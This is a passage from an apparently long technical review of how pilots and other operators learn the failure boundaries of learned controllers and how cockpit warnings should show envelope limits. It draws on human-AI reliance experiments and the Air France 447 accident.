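| Seven bars, Helldin and colleagues | Faster takeovers | Not tested |
| Uncertainty symbol, Beller and colleagues | More time before a collision | Better general knowledge that automation can fail |
| ODD messages, Ohtani and colleagues | Depended on wording | Not tested |
| Causes only, 2023, Matsuo and colleagues | Less hesitation in early drives | Better knowledge, no clear change in collisions |
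| Causes and reasons, 2026, Matsuo and colleagues | Not tested | Better |

The entries for Helldin and Beller could also reflect some prediction. If the bars fall before the car gets into difficulty, a driver may prepare early and then appear to react quickly. But the prediction came from the display, and the driver may not know which condition made the bars fall. To find out whether the driver could also predict the failure, an experimenter would have to remove the bars for a few drives, as Matsuo and colleagues removed the request.

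How much this matters depends on whether the display can reliably warn of the event in advance. If the boundary is a motorway exit, responding quickly to a message is enough, because the system can give plenty of notice, but it is not enough for a condition that the monitor cannot detect. For example, if the caution light stays off over snow-covered fields, a pilot who has learned only to respond quickly to the light has no advantage.

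### Flight-envelope displays for pilots

Pilots already use live displays of another boundary, the aircraft's safe flight envelope. If an aircraft flies too slowly for its weight and manoeuvre, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Many airliners mark the dangerous speeds with a coloured band on the airspeed scale, and a stick shaker vibrates the controls as the aircraft nears a stall. Engineers have also designed control sticks that stiffen near a limit, so pilots can feel the boundary while looking elsewhere.

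These aids resemble the ACC display because physics supplies the limit. The stalling speed is

V = √(2nW ÷ ρSC),

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ is air density, S is wing area and C is the greatest lift coefficient that the wing can produce. The load factor n is 1 in level flight and rises in a turn. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at about 119 knots in a level turn with 45 degrees of bank. A display can move the band up the scale as the turn tightens, and the pilot can see the margin shrink before the stall.

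A simulator trial of such a display can test whether pilots keep a larger margin, or recover sooner, when they see or feel an approximately correct boundary. Good results would support showing pilots a moving limit, but they would apply only partly to a learned controller, because no similar equation uses wind, light, runway markings and training history to predict where a network will fail. Engineers have to estimate that point from tests, and the estimate may need to change when they retrain the network.

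It is also clearer how to move away from a stall. Flying faster increases the margin, at least until the aircraft approaches other limits. With a learned controller, conditions that seem easier to a person may be harder for the network, as the failures on well-lit runway markings showed. A single dial labelled "distance from failure" would imply an ordering of conditions by difficulty that may not exist.

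The stall limit applies to the aircraft whoever is flying, so a pilot who takes over still has to restore the speed margin. Taking over may remove a learned controller's limit, however, because the pilot can land in conditions that the network never encountered. Seeing a limit therefore helps only if the pilot also knows which kind of action is needed.

Even a display of a physical limit can be wrong if it omits something that changes the limit. If ice reduces the wing's maximum lift coefficient by a quarter, the 100-knot stalling speed rises to about 115 knots, but a display that assumes a clean wing still shows 100. At 110 knots, it would show a 10-knot margin even though the wing had already stalled. Engineers know which term in the equation to correct for ice, but there may be no term for a condition omitted from the landing controller's training.

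The crosswind limit is the part of the landing controller's envelope most like an aerodynamic limit, because an independent sensor can measure the wind and a display can show 13 knots against a limit of 15. A display could also mark the combination of 14 knots and 3,200 m visibility as thinly covered, since engineers can count the training approaches there, but the pilot could not tell from that count whether this landing was about to go wrong.

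## Does telling people what a model was trained on, or where it errs, improve their reliance?

Telling people where a machine-learning model errs can improve their decisions if the errors follow a pattern that people can recognise. Showing people only that a model makes mistakes has helped less. Unlike the display studies in the previous section, most of the experiments below concern machine-learning models, but few of those models control anything. Usually a person receives a model's advice on a single case, such as whether a hotel review is genuine, and accepts or overrules it.

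### Simple and consistent error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses "error boundary" to mean the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. This boundary can fall well inside the operating envelope, because the envelope records what the designers intend rather than how the model performs. A person who knows the boundary can accept the model's output where it is right and override it where it is wrong.

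Simplicity, which Bansal and colleagues call parsimony, depends on how many conditions it takes to describe the errors. Suppose the landing controller fails whenever the crosswind is above 12 knots and visibility is below 4,000 m. A pilot then has to learn one rule with two conditions. If the controller also fails whenever the sun is low and the runway has basic markings, the pilot has to learn two rules. The error boundary is consistent, or "non-stochastic", if the controller fails every time a rule applies and never otherwise.

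To test both properties, Bansal and colleagues used a game with a simulated AI called Marvin, which advised players whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that computed the right answer. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper, describes the same game and payments. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and computing earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

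4p > 16(1 − p), or p > 0.8.

Workers could not tell from the objects which were defective, so they could score well only by learning when Marvin erred. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue circles. The worker eventually realised that colour did not matter, and made most of the wrong decisions before about round 45.

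Workers scored higher when one two-condition rule described the errors than when two did, and lower when the objects had more visible features. This is partly because adding a second rule or more features increases the number of possible explanations, so more of them fit the first few errors a worker sees. With three yes-or-no features, such as whether an object is large, there are 12 possible rules that join two conditions, and with six features there are 60. If two such rules describe the errors, there are 66 possible pairs with three features and 1,770 with six.

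Fewer conditions sometimes helped, but when the boundary was a single rule, scores rose as the rule gained conditions, because the errors became more specific.

The consistency of Marvin's errors made a larger difference. When Marvin erred only on objects the rule covered, workers improved with practice, even if Marvin was sometimes right about those objects. But when Marvin erred on 85 percent of the objects the rule covered and 15 percent of the others, workers improved very little, and only about half chose the best action. If errors occur only on covered objects, a single error eliminates every candidate rule that does not cover that object. Otherwise, no single result eliminates any rule, and workers have to keep rough counts for many kinds of object.

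The payments may partly explain this result. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, accepting its advice where the rule did not apply earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of 4, so workers had less to gain from learning the boundary. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones. This would have removed some honest workers who never found the boundary, so the game may be harder than the published scores suggest.

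Real boundaries can be far less consistent than Marvin's. Dario and colleagues' runway detector erred almost as often inside its approach cone as outside it. A pilot could not learn that boundary from experience, and being told about it would help little.

In a later paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy. Evidence on which kinds of error people can predict has accumulated slowly. *Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026, still notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI error.

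### Describing the failures in advance

Marvin's players learned by losing money. Pilots should not have to learn where a landing controller fails by trial and error, and the alternative is to tell them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues tested "behaviour descriptions", details of how a model performs on subgroups of cases. For the landing controller, one might be "misjudges the far end of the runway on 3 in 10 approaches into low sun".

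Cabrera and colleagues found that describing a model's behavior to the people working with it can make them more accurate, both by helping them spot its failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it is more accurate. A pilot who knows that low sun causes the controller's errors, for example, would have less reason to switch it off in rain. The studies had 225 participants in total and covered three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying birds. If the participants were divided evenly, there were only about 75 per task, so the size of the benefit in any one task is uncertain.

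The benefit also depends on how concentrated the model's errors are. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 cases. The model is right on 80, and a person working alone would be right 65 percent of the time on any kind of case. The description names a subgroup of 20 cases, and the person overrides the model on all 20 and no others.

| Model's errors | Model right in the subgroup | Model right elsewhere | Correct if the person always follows the model | Correct if the person overrides in the subgroup |
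|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in the subgroup | 6 of 20 | 74 of 80 | 80 | 87 |
| Spread evenly | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 80 | 77 |

Overriding helps only where the person is more accurate than the model. A description can also do harm by making people doubt the model in general. If the person in the first row also overrode the model on 20 of the other 80 cases, the total would fall from 87 to about 81.5, erasing most of the benefit.

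Developers have to find the subgroup before they can describe it, and Cabrera and colleagues expect them to find it by testing and revising the system. For a vision-based controller, this can require a systematic search, as it did in the taxiing studies that traced failures to runway markings.

### Knowing that a model errs, but not when

In *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to improve people's reliance on a model by having them find faults in its work. The 234 online participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests, with advice from BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained further on this task. Coloured highlights marked the ten words that contributed most to each of its answers.

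Participants judged each review without help, then saw the model's advice and made a final decision. They did this for two sets of ten reviews, and the model was right on eight in each set. Between the sets, 177 participants did an exercise in which they corrected the highlights in eight reviews, judged whether the advice was right and received feedback. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback. The table gives the averages for those who did the exercise.

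| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the model was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The values in the last two rows fell, but they should have risen if the exercise had taught people to tell good advice from bad. Participants would have scored 80 percent by always following the model.

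The fall in reliance does not establish that showing people a model's weaknesses makes them rely on it less. He and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in accuracy after the exercise, but no significant difference in reliance between the groups, including the one that did no debugging. Participants spent an average of about 51 minutes on the study, so some of the decline may have come from fatigue. Still, the experiment gives no support for the exercise.

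The examples may have made the exercise less effective. The model was wrong on half of the debugging reviews but only a fifth of the others, so participants could reasonably have concluded that it was less accurate than it was. They had already underestimated it, guessing that it was right on about six reviews in ten. The switching rate fell most, from 39 to 29 percent, among those who saw the model's wrong answers first, although He and colleagues found no significant effect of order.

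The exercise in He's study was meant to teach participants that both the advice and the highlights can be wrong, but it gave them no rule for when the advice would be wrong. Behaviour descriptions provide such a rule. A pilot who learns only that the landing controller "sometimes fails" is in the same position as those participants, and can do little except trust it less everywhere.

General information about a system can also raise trust in it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that four types of information about a machine-learning system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. A page in the manual about a controller's training data might therefore reassure pilots, even if the manufacturer meant it as a caution.

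Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance depended on how much the model agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. Pilots are probably most confident in easy conditions, so if a landing controller flies as they would in light wind, they may also trust it on a hazy approach with a 14-knot crosswind.

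### Cases unlike the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately left gaps in the training data. For two tasks about defendants in American courts, they trained a linear model only on people above a certain age, then tested it on younger defendants as well. For a third task, predicting someone's profession from a biography, they left short biographies out of the training data. In the table, "familiar" means similar to the training data.

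| Prediction | Training data | Model: familiar | Model: unfamiliar | People alone: familiar | People alone: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release before trial | Aged 25 or over | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending within two years | Aged 26 or over | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | At least 281 characters | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

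Each task had 1,296 participants, each judging ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues divided the participants into six groups of 216 that received different help during practice and during the test. Some had no help from the model. Others saw its answer with the important features highlighted, and some could also change a feature, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed.

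On familiar cases, people using the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, but people never did significantly better than the model. Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over fixed ones, although people in the two court tasks found them more useful. A pilot's opinion that an explanation is helpful would therefore be poor evidence that it improves decisions.

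People agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on defendants unfamiliar to the model than on familiar ones. In the pretrial release task, they were also less likely to agree with its wrong answers on the unfamiliar defendants. The same differences appeared in the group that had never seen the model's predictions, so at least part of the difference arose because people and the model judge young defendants differently, not because people sensed when the model was likely to be wrong. For biographies, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases.

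None of the six groups tested the effect of telling people about the age cut-off. The accuracy figures suggest it would have helped very little. In the first task, someone who followed the model for defendants of 25 and over and used their own judgement for the rest would have been right on about 62.2 percent of an even mixture of cases, compared with 61.7 percent for someone who always followed the model. In the other two tasks, the model was more accurate than people even on unfamiliar cases, so overriding it on those cases would have lowered accuracy.

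A warning that an input is unlike the training data is not enough to justify overriding the model, because the person also needs to know whether they would do better themselves. A pilot landing by hand in a 14-knot crosswind would probably do better than a controller with a fault in those conditions, but online participants predicting reoffending were only slightly better than chance.

*You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studies reliance under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a landing controller trained in summer is used in winter. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studies teaching people about machine learning in general. Such teaching could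 explain to a pilot why unfamiliar conditions matter, but the pilot would still need information about the manufacturer's data to know which conditions are unfamiliar to a particular controller.

### When an update moves the boundary

What a person learns about a model's errors can become wrong when the manufacturer retrains the model. Bansal and colleagues summarise their earlier work, in which updating to a more accurate model could make the person and model perform worse together, because the new model made errors on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

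The payments in Marvin's game show how large the effect could be. Suppose the old model is right on 80 objects in 100 and a worker knows exactly which. The worker accepts the advice on those and computes the rest, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents. The new model is right on 90 objects, but 8 of its 10 errors are on objects the old model got right. Its backward compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 90 percent. A worker who has not learned the new boundary accepts the same 80 pieces of advice and earns

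72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents.

The model now makes half as many errors, and the worker earns half as much. If the manufacturer of the landing controller reported only that the new version fails less often, pilots would not know they had to change anything. They would also need a list of conditions in which the old version worked and the new one does not. Bansal and colleagues recommend limiting such new errors during training, which would shorten the list.

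### Deciding when to stop an agent

Unlike the models described so far, whose advice takes effect only if a person accepts it, a learned controller acts unless someone stops it. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) formally models a person's decision whether to take over. Taking over carries a fixed penalty and gives the person control for a set number of time steps. It is worthwhile when the person expects to gain more than the penalty by controlling the system for those steps.

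To help people judge this, Menkes and colleagues show them a policy summary, a small set of recorded episodes chosen to convey how the agent behaves. Their software trains a classifier to imitate the agent from the episodes in a candidate summary, then tests how well it predicts the agent's actions in other situations. The summary's score is the average of

log P(a | s),

where P(a | s) is the probability that the classifier gave to the action a that the agent actually took in situation s. A search procedure then combines episodes from high-scoring summaries to find better ones.

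The experiment used a simulated car on a four-lane highway. A controller trained by reinforcement learning drove well in three lanes. In the leftmost lane, the researchers substituted a crude policy that relied on a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. They showed 160 people five episodes each, from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. The participants then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on the five pairs that had a correct answer (p = 0.02). They were also more likely to identify driving in the leftmost lane as needing intervention.

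Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a learned flight controller, because the system acts by itself and people had to anticipate its failures. But the fault was very simple and consistent, since it depended on one visible condition. Participants always had to choose one of the two scenes, so the experiment could not measure unnecessary takeovers, and the scenes were paused, so it could not measure timing. Every participant saw a summary, so the difference could mean that the better summary helped, that the worse one misled people, or both.

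A summary could also score well while leaving out rare weaknesses, because the score is an average. Suppose an agent performs badly in 2 percent of situations. A summary that raises the classifier's probability for the agent's action in those situations from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.02 × ln 9 ≈ 0.044 to the score. A summary that raises it from 0.80 to 0.85 in all other situations adds 0.98 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.059. The software would choose the second summary, although the first would be far more useful to someone deciding when to take over. Choosing recordings at random would probably miss rare conditions too. If one landing in 500 combines strong wind with poor visibility, five random recordings have about a 1 percent chance of including such a landing.

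In a pilot study, participants saw a summary of one agent's behavior and then had to pick out that agent from others that behaved differently. When the summary contained collisions, participants tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of the agents' speeds or lane changes. A training video for the landing controller that ended in a crash could have the same problem, because pilots might remember the crash but not the crosswind before it.

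People can also use what they know about a failure to prevent it. For a user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers built specific failures into game-playing agents. One agent stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could place their units to draw the enemy out of that corner. They also made better choices about when to switch the agent on. Some of this advantage may have come from skill, because good players would probably find the failure condition sooner.

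A pilot who knew that the landing controller had trouble with strong wind and haze together could similarly ask for a runway better aligned with the wind, and then keep using the controller without having to take over close to the ground. As with the highway agent, though, the researchers had planted a failure that followed an exact rule, and a real controller's failures may not follow one.

### Systems that report their own expected success

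A robot or aircraft could instead estimate its own chance of completing a task and report it before starting. Conlon and colleagues (2022) studied robots that do this. The operator then doesn't have to combine separate limits on wind, visibility and light, because a report such as "Expected success on this approach: 80 percent" accounts for all three, if the system has modelled them.

One way to estimate the chance of success is to simulate the task many times from the current conditions and count the successes. With 80 successes in 100 simulated landings, the margin of sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way. More simulations narrow that margin, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If snow covers the surrounding fields and the simulator leaves it out, the system reports a high chance of success for a view that the network has never processed.

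The estimated chance of success must also be very high to justify using a landing controller. In Marvin's game, a wrong acceptance lost four times as much as a correct one gained, so accepting was worthwhile only when the chance of success was above 80 percent. If a failed landing were 1,000 times as bad as a successful one is good, the threshold would be about 99.9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 simulated landings without a failure, in a simulator they had reason to trust. A self-assessment may therefore be more useful for ruling out bad approaches than for certifying good ones.

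### From online participants to pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were lay people making one judgement at a time. Liu and colleagues set no time limit and kept each case on the screen until the person answered. A pilot supervising a landing gets no such prompt to make a judgement when the wind rises. An error description that helps people judge satellite images could therefore go unused during an approach, just as many of Zhang and colleagues' drivers did not use the warning about dark tunnels.

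The models in the experiments by Liu, He and their colleagues were also wrong in 16 to 45 percent of cases, far more often than an approved controller would be. At those rates people have many chances to use what they know. If a landing controller failed on one approach in 1,000, a pilot who flew 200 approaches a year would see a failure about once in five years. Pilots could not then learn slowly by trial and error, as people did in Marvin's game. The manufacturer's descriptions would matter more to pilots than descriptions did to the online workers, but pilots would also have more time to forget them.

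Some of the results probably carry over better to air traffic control. A learned tool can propose how to separate two aircraft, and the air traffic controller decides whether to use the advice, much as He's participants did. The controller can also check the proposal against the radar picture, but has to decide by a deadline while watching other aircraft. A description such as "often proposes late turns when both aircraft are descending" might still help, because the controller can see both conditions on the screen.

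Expertise also affects whether extra caution helps. Online participants overrode models that were often better than they were, so their extra caution lowered accuracy. A pilot who can land safely by hand loses less by overriding a good controller and gains more by overriding a bad one, at least if the pilot takes over early enough. The drop in accuracy that He and colleagues measured is therefore a weak argument against telling pilots where a controller performs poorly.

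None of these experiments showed operators a learned controller's training coverage and then tested whether they could predict its behaviour near the edge of that coverage. Liu and colleagues knew exactly what was missing from the training data but did not test the effect of telling people. Cabrera and colleagues described performance on subgroups, not how much training data each subgroup had. Menkes and colleagues showed people an agent's behaviour, but the weakness they planted was unrelated to a gap in training.

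A direct test would have to include approaches where training coverage is a poor guide to performance. The landing controller might perform well at 14 knots in 3,200 m visibility despite having little training data there, and fail on well-marked runways that were common in training. Pilots who saw only a coverage map would predict both wrongly, while pilots who saw test results by condition could predict both correctly. The experimenters should also ask pilots to predict what the controller will do on particular approaches, not to explain how it works in general. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies that elicited people's understanding of AI systems, describes the use of the mental model concept as fragmented and the methods as diverse, so a finding that pilots "understood the controller better" could mean something different in each study.

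## How should the system signal that it is near or outside its envelope?

A cockpit signal has to work for a pilot who learned where the controller tends to fail but has forgotten by the time of the approach, or is busy talking to the tower. Experiments have tested only a few of the design choices for such a signal, so the case for a particular design rests partly on accident investigations and partly on arithmetic.

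### Which states to distinguish

An unlit warning light could mean that the crosswind is 6 knots, that it is half a knot below the limit, or that the wind sensor has failed. A display with four states distinguishes these cases. The table applies the four states to the landing controller.

| State | Example | Message | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Crosswind 6 knots, visibility 9,000 m | "Within listed limits" | Supervise normally |
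| Approaching | Crosswind 13.5 knots and rising | "Crosswind 13.5, limit 15" | Prepare to fly manually |
| Outside | Crosswind 16 knots | "Fly manually. Crosswind 16, limit 15" | Take over, or abandon the approach if low |
| Unable to check | No visibility reading | "Visibility not monitored" | Ask the tower, and treat the state as outside if there is no answer |

The message in the first row makes a limited claim because the monitor checks only six parameters. A green light labelled "safe" would stay on over snow-covered fields because snow cover is not one of them.

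Two parameters can be in different states at the same time. If the crosswind is 16 knots and the visibility sensor has failed, the display should show the crosswind message first but keep the visibility message in view. Otherwise the pilot might think everything is in order once the wind drops.

The main objection to using four states is that they are harder to learn than two, especially when one seldom appears. A designer could merge "unable to check" with "outside", since a pilot should not engage the controller in either state. During an approach, however, a merged warning would end the automatic landing every time a sensor failed. With separate warnings, a pilot who learns from the tower that visibility is 6,000 m can continue.

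### A warning that stopped while the danger continued

The loss of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is a strong argument for a separate "unable to check" state. The aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, had no learned controller, but its stall warning depended on a validity check, as a runtime monitor might. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French accident investigation authority (BEA), explains the check.

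The warning sounded when the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, passed a threshold. The sensors for this angle need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the computers treated the angle as invalid if all three airspeed measurements were below 60 knots. The warning could not sound in that case. One purpose of this rule was to prevent false warnings.

During the flight, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. In less than a minute, the pilots' control inputs had taken the aircraft out of its flight envelope. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Soon after the captain returned to the cockpit from his rest, the warning stopped because the measured speeds had fallen too low for it to work, but the aircraft remained stalled until it hit the sea.

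The warning then began to do the opposite of what a pilot would expect. Pushing the nose down, the correct response to a stall, reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speed, which made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot appears to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which stopped the warning. Someone who judged only by the sound would have concluded that pulling up was helping, though nobody can know whether this pilot reasoned that way.

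The BEA considers that it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft by the time the captain returned, so the stall warning's silence probably did not change the outcome. The BEA still recommended that EASA require a review of how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low.

The landing controller could have the same fault. Suppose heavy snow reduces visibility below 3,000 m and the warning comes on. The snow then covers the visibility sensor, the readings stop, and the warning turns off as conditions get worse. A better display would keep the warning on and add, "Visibility below limit at last reading. Not monitored now." The warning might then stay on after the snow had passed, but the pilot could correct this by asking the tower, which a pilot would have no reason to do if the warning had wrongly turned off.

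### How early to warn

Suppose visibility is 4,000 m and falling by 250 m a minute. The time left before it reaches the 3,000 m limit is

(4,000 − 3,000) ÷ 250 = 4 minutes.

Suppose a controller can be relied on only when visibility is at least 3,000 m. If visibility were falling by 250 m a minute, a warning fixed at 3,500 m would give the pilot two minutes' notice. If it were falling by 1,000 m a minute, the same warning would give only 30 seconds. Engineers can instead set the warning by the time left before visibility reaches the limit. To give two minutes' notice, it would come on at 3,500 m in the first case and at 5,000 m in the second.

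Whether the pilot needs the warning also depends on when the aircraft will land. At 130 knots on a typical 3-degree approach, an aircraft descends about 690 feet a minute. From 2,000 feet it would land in just under three minutes, with visibility still above the limit at about 3,275 m. From 3,500 feet it would reach the visibility limit while still about 740 feet above the ground. If the system predicts this at 3,500 feet, the pilot has four minutes to choose between landing by hand and going elsewhere. If it waits until the limit is reached, the pilot has only about one minute before touchdown to make that choice.

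These predictions are sensitive to measurement error. If each visibility reading can be off by 100 m in either direction, two readings a minute apart could give any rate from 50 to 450 m a minute, and the estimated time left could range from 20 minutes to just over 2. Readings four minutes apart would narrow the estimate to between 3.3 and 5 minutes, but it would respond slowly when fog suddenly thickens. A designer could combine the two methods, so that the warning comes on at 3,500 m whatever the trend, and earlier if visibility is clearly falling fast.

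Warning earlier also causes more false alarms, because the fog may stop thickening or the wind may drop before the aircraft reaches the limit. False alarms already outnumbered true ones in the base-rate example above. One way to limit the harm is to make the early message silent and factual, and to use sound only at the limit.

Existing rules do not specify how many seconds of warning a pilot needs. EASA leaves "timely" undefined in EXP-19. The UN rules let a car begin to stop 10 seconds after a transition demand, but an aircraft on approach cannot stop. The closest equivalent is to climb away and try again, and something still has to fly the aircraft during the climb. A manufacturer would have to measure how long pilots take to respond, using slow responses as well as the average, and set the warning time from those measurements.

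### Why the warning should clear at a lower value

Crosswind changes faster than visibility because of gusts. Suppose the landing controller's warning comes on whenever the crosswind is above 13 knots and goes off whenever it is below. Ten readings, taken five seconds apart, might be

12.4, 13.3, 12.7, 13.5, 12.8, 13.2, 12.1, 13.4, 12.6, 13.1.

The warning would come on five times in 45 seconds, although the wind had hardly changed. If it instead came on above 13 knots and went off only below 11, it would come on once and stay on. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching a boiler on and off every few seconds.

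The gap between the two values has to be larger than the usual swing between gusts. In the example the readings vary by 1.4 knots, so a gap of 2 knots is enough. That gap would be too small on a day when the wind swings between 10 and 16 knots. The designer could then also require readings to stay below 11 knots for 30 seconds before the warning clears. The delay should apply only to clearing the warning, because a delay in turning it on would give the pilot less notice.

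Flight 447 offers some evidence that intermittent warnings do harm. BEA concluded that the repeated starting and stopping of the stall warning may have made it considerably harder for the captain to analyse the situation. On earlier flights that BEA examined, turbulence had set off brief stall warnings, sometimes so short that the recorded voice did not finish the words. Those crews tended to treat the warnings as spurious.

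The drawback is that the same wind speed can produce two different displays. At 12 knots, the warning is off if the wind has been rising and on if it has been falling. A pilot who compares the display with the wind reading may think the monitor is faulty. The warning could prevent this by showing the wind speed at which it will clear.

Returning control to the system needs similar care. After the accident, EASA directed crews who had lost their airspeed readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds. Flight 447's flight directors, bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, had no such delay. They disappeared and reappeared by themselves several times, and BEA argues that each reappearance implied that their guidance was valid. The autopilot, by contrast, came back on only if a pilot pressed a button. BEA recommended reviewing whether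 the crew should also have to act before the flight directors reappear. This suggests that when the wind drops, the landing controller should become available again but not switch itself on.

### When there is no time to warn

Some exits from the envelope seem sudden but can be anticipated. The landing controller's later rule lowers the crosswind limit to 10 knots when visibility is below 4,000 m. With a crosswind of 12 knots and visibility of 4,050 m, every value is within limits. If visibility falls to 3,800 m a minute later, the same wind is 2 knots above the new limit. The monitor can avoid surprising the operator by treating 4,000 m as the visibility limit whenever the crosswind is above 10 knots.

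Other exits come without notice, such as when the aircraft enters a fog bank or the camera fails. Suppose a pilot needs eight seconds to understand the situation and take control. At 130 knots, the aircraft travels about 535 m in that time and descends 92 feet. If the exit happens at 200 feet, the aircraft loses nearly half its height before the pilot takes control.

The controller or a backup therefore has to keep the aircraft safe for those seconds. The manufacturer can train and test the controller somewhat beyond the limits in the manual, as the engineers did with heading angles. That helps in a sudden gust but not if the camera has stopped working. In that case, the aircraft needs a backup that can hold its attitude or begin a climb without seeing the runway.

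Operators should also be able to act on the message without first diagnosing the problem. For example, "Go around", the standard instruction to abandon a landing and climb, tells a pilot at 200 feet all they need to know at that moment. The system can report the cause once the aircraft is climbing.

Avoiding the need for a fast response is better still. If the forecast includes patches of fog, the airline could require a pilot to land by hand or to keep both hands on the controls throughout the approach. The drawback is that the controller is unavailable, or saves little effort, on some mornings when it would have worked well.

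### Whether to name the cause

On flight 447, several computers detected that the airspeed measurements were inconsistent, but the pilots received no message identifying this problem. The messages they did receive were about its consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting and a change in how the flight controls responded. These messages also replaced one another quickly, and reading them took time that the pilots needed for flying. The crew noticed that the speeds were missing but never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases.

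This accident is evidence for naming the cause in one message instead of showing a separate message for each consequence. But it is only one accident, and a clear message might not have been enough for pilots who had never practised the procedure at high altitude. In the driving experiments, hearing the cause improved drivers' knowledge of the limits, but did not by itself clearly improve takeovers.

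An alert can easily name the cause when the monitor has measured it, as in "Crosswind 16, limit 15", which the pilot can check against another source. An out-of-distribution detector can show only that a camera image differs from the training images, so "Camera view unfamiliar" is an accurate message, though less satisfying than a specific cause. If the designer added a guess, such as "low sun", and the real reason was snow on the fields, the pilot might wait for a cloud to cover the sun and then trust the controller again.

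### Whether to state the required action

In the Japanese experiment on takeover messages, drivers who saw only "Highway Exit" tended to continue what they were doing. The landing controller's message should therefore give the action before the reason, as in "Fly manually. Crosswind 16."

An instruction can be wrong, however, if the system calculates it from the same faulty data that caused the problem. On flight 447, the flight directors could show steering commands that contradicted what a pilot should do in a stall. BEA was not sure that the crew followed them, but recommended that the flight director bars either disappear or show suitable commands when the stall warning sounds. "Fly manually" remains correct even if the controller has the wrong position for the runway, but "steer left" may not be, so the message should leave out directions that depend on suspect data.

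The right action also varies with height, as in the 1,000-foot procedure that illustrated EXP-18. The display can apply that rule and show only the instruction for the current height, so the pilot has less to remember. But pilots may then stop thinking about whether the instruction fits the situation. For example, a pilot told to go around when there is a thunderstorm ahead has to be willing to do something else.

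### Whether to show the status all the time

The experiments with adaptive cruise control favoured continuous information over occasional warnings, but people can stop noticing a display that is always on. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes earlier work in which participants kept relying too much on a system even though it continuously displayed a reliability indicator. An additional signal, given when over-reliance was detected, changed their behaviour.

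Fukuchi and Yamada tested whether software could choose when a cue is worth showing. Their participants, recruited online in Japan, each saw 60 distorted images of five letters and digits and decided whether to type the characters themselves or leave each image to an AI. The AI had learned from only two of the four styles of image, so it was much better at some than at others. The researchers chose the mix of images so that the AI succeeded on half of them. The cue was the AI's confidence in its answer.

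A second model, trained on the choices of 151 earlier participants, predicted how likely a person was to choose the AI with the cue and without it. If p is the AI's chance of success and r is the predicted chance that the person will choose it, the software compares

|r with cue − p| and |r without cue − p|.

The software shows the cue when the model predicts that this will bring the participant's probability of choosing the AI sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of success. For one image, the AI's chance of success was 85.4 percent. The model predicted that the participant would choose the AI with a probability of 65.7 percent with the cue and 34.9 percent without it. The cue would reduce the gap from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the software showed it, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

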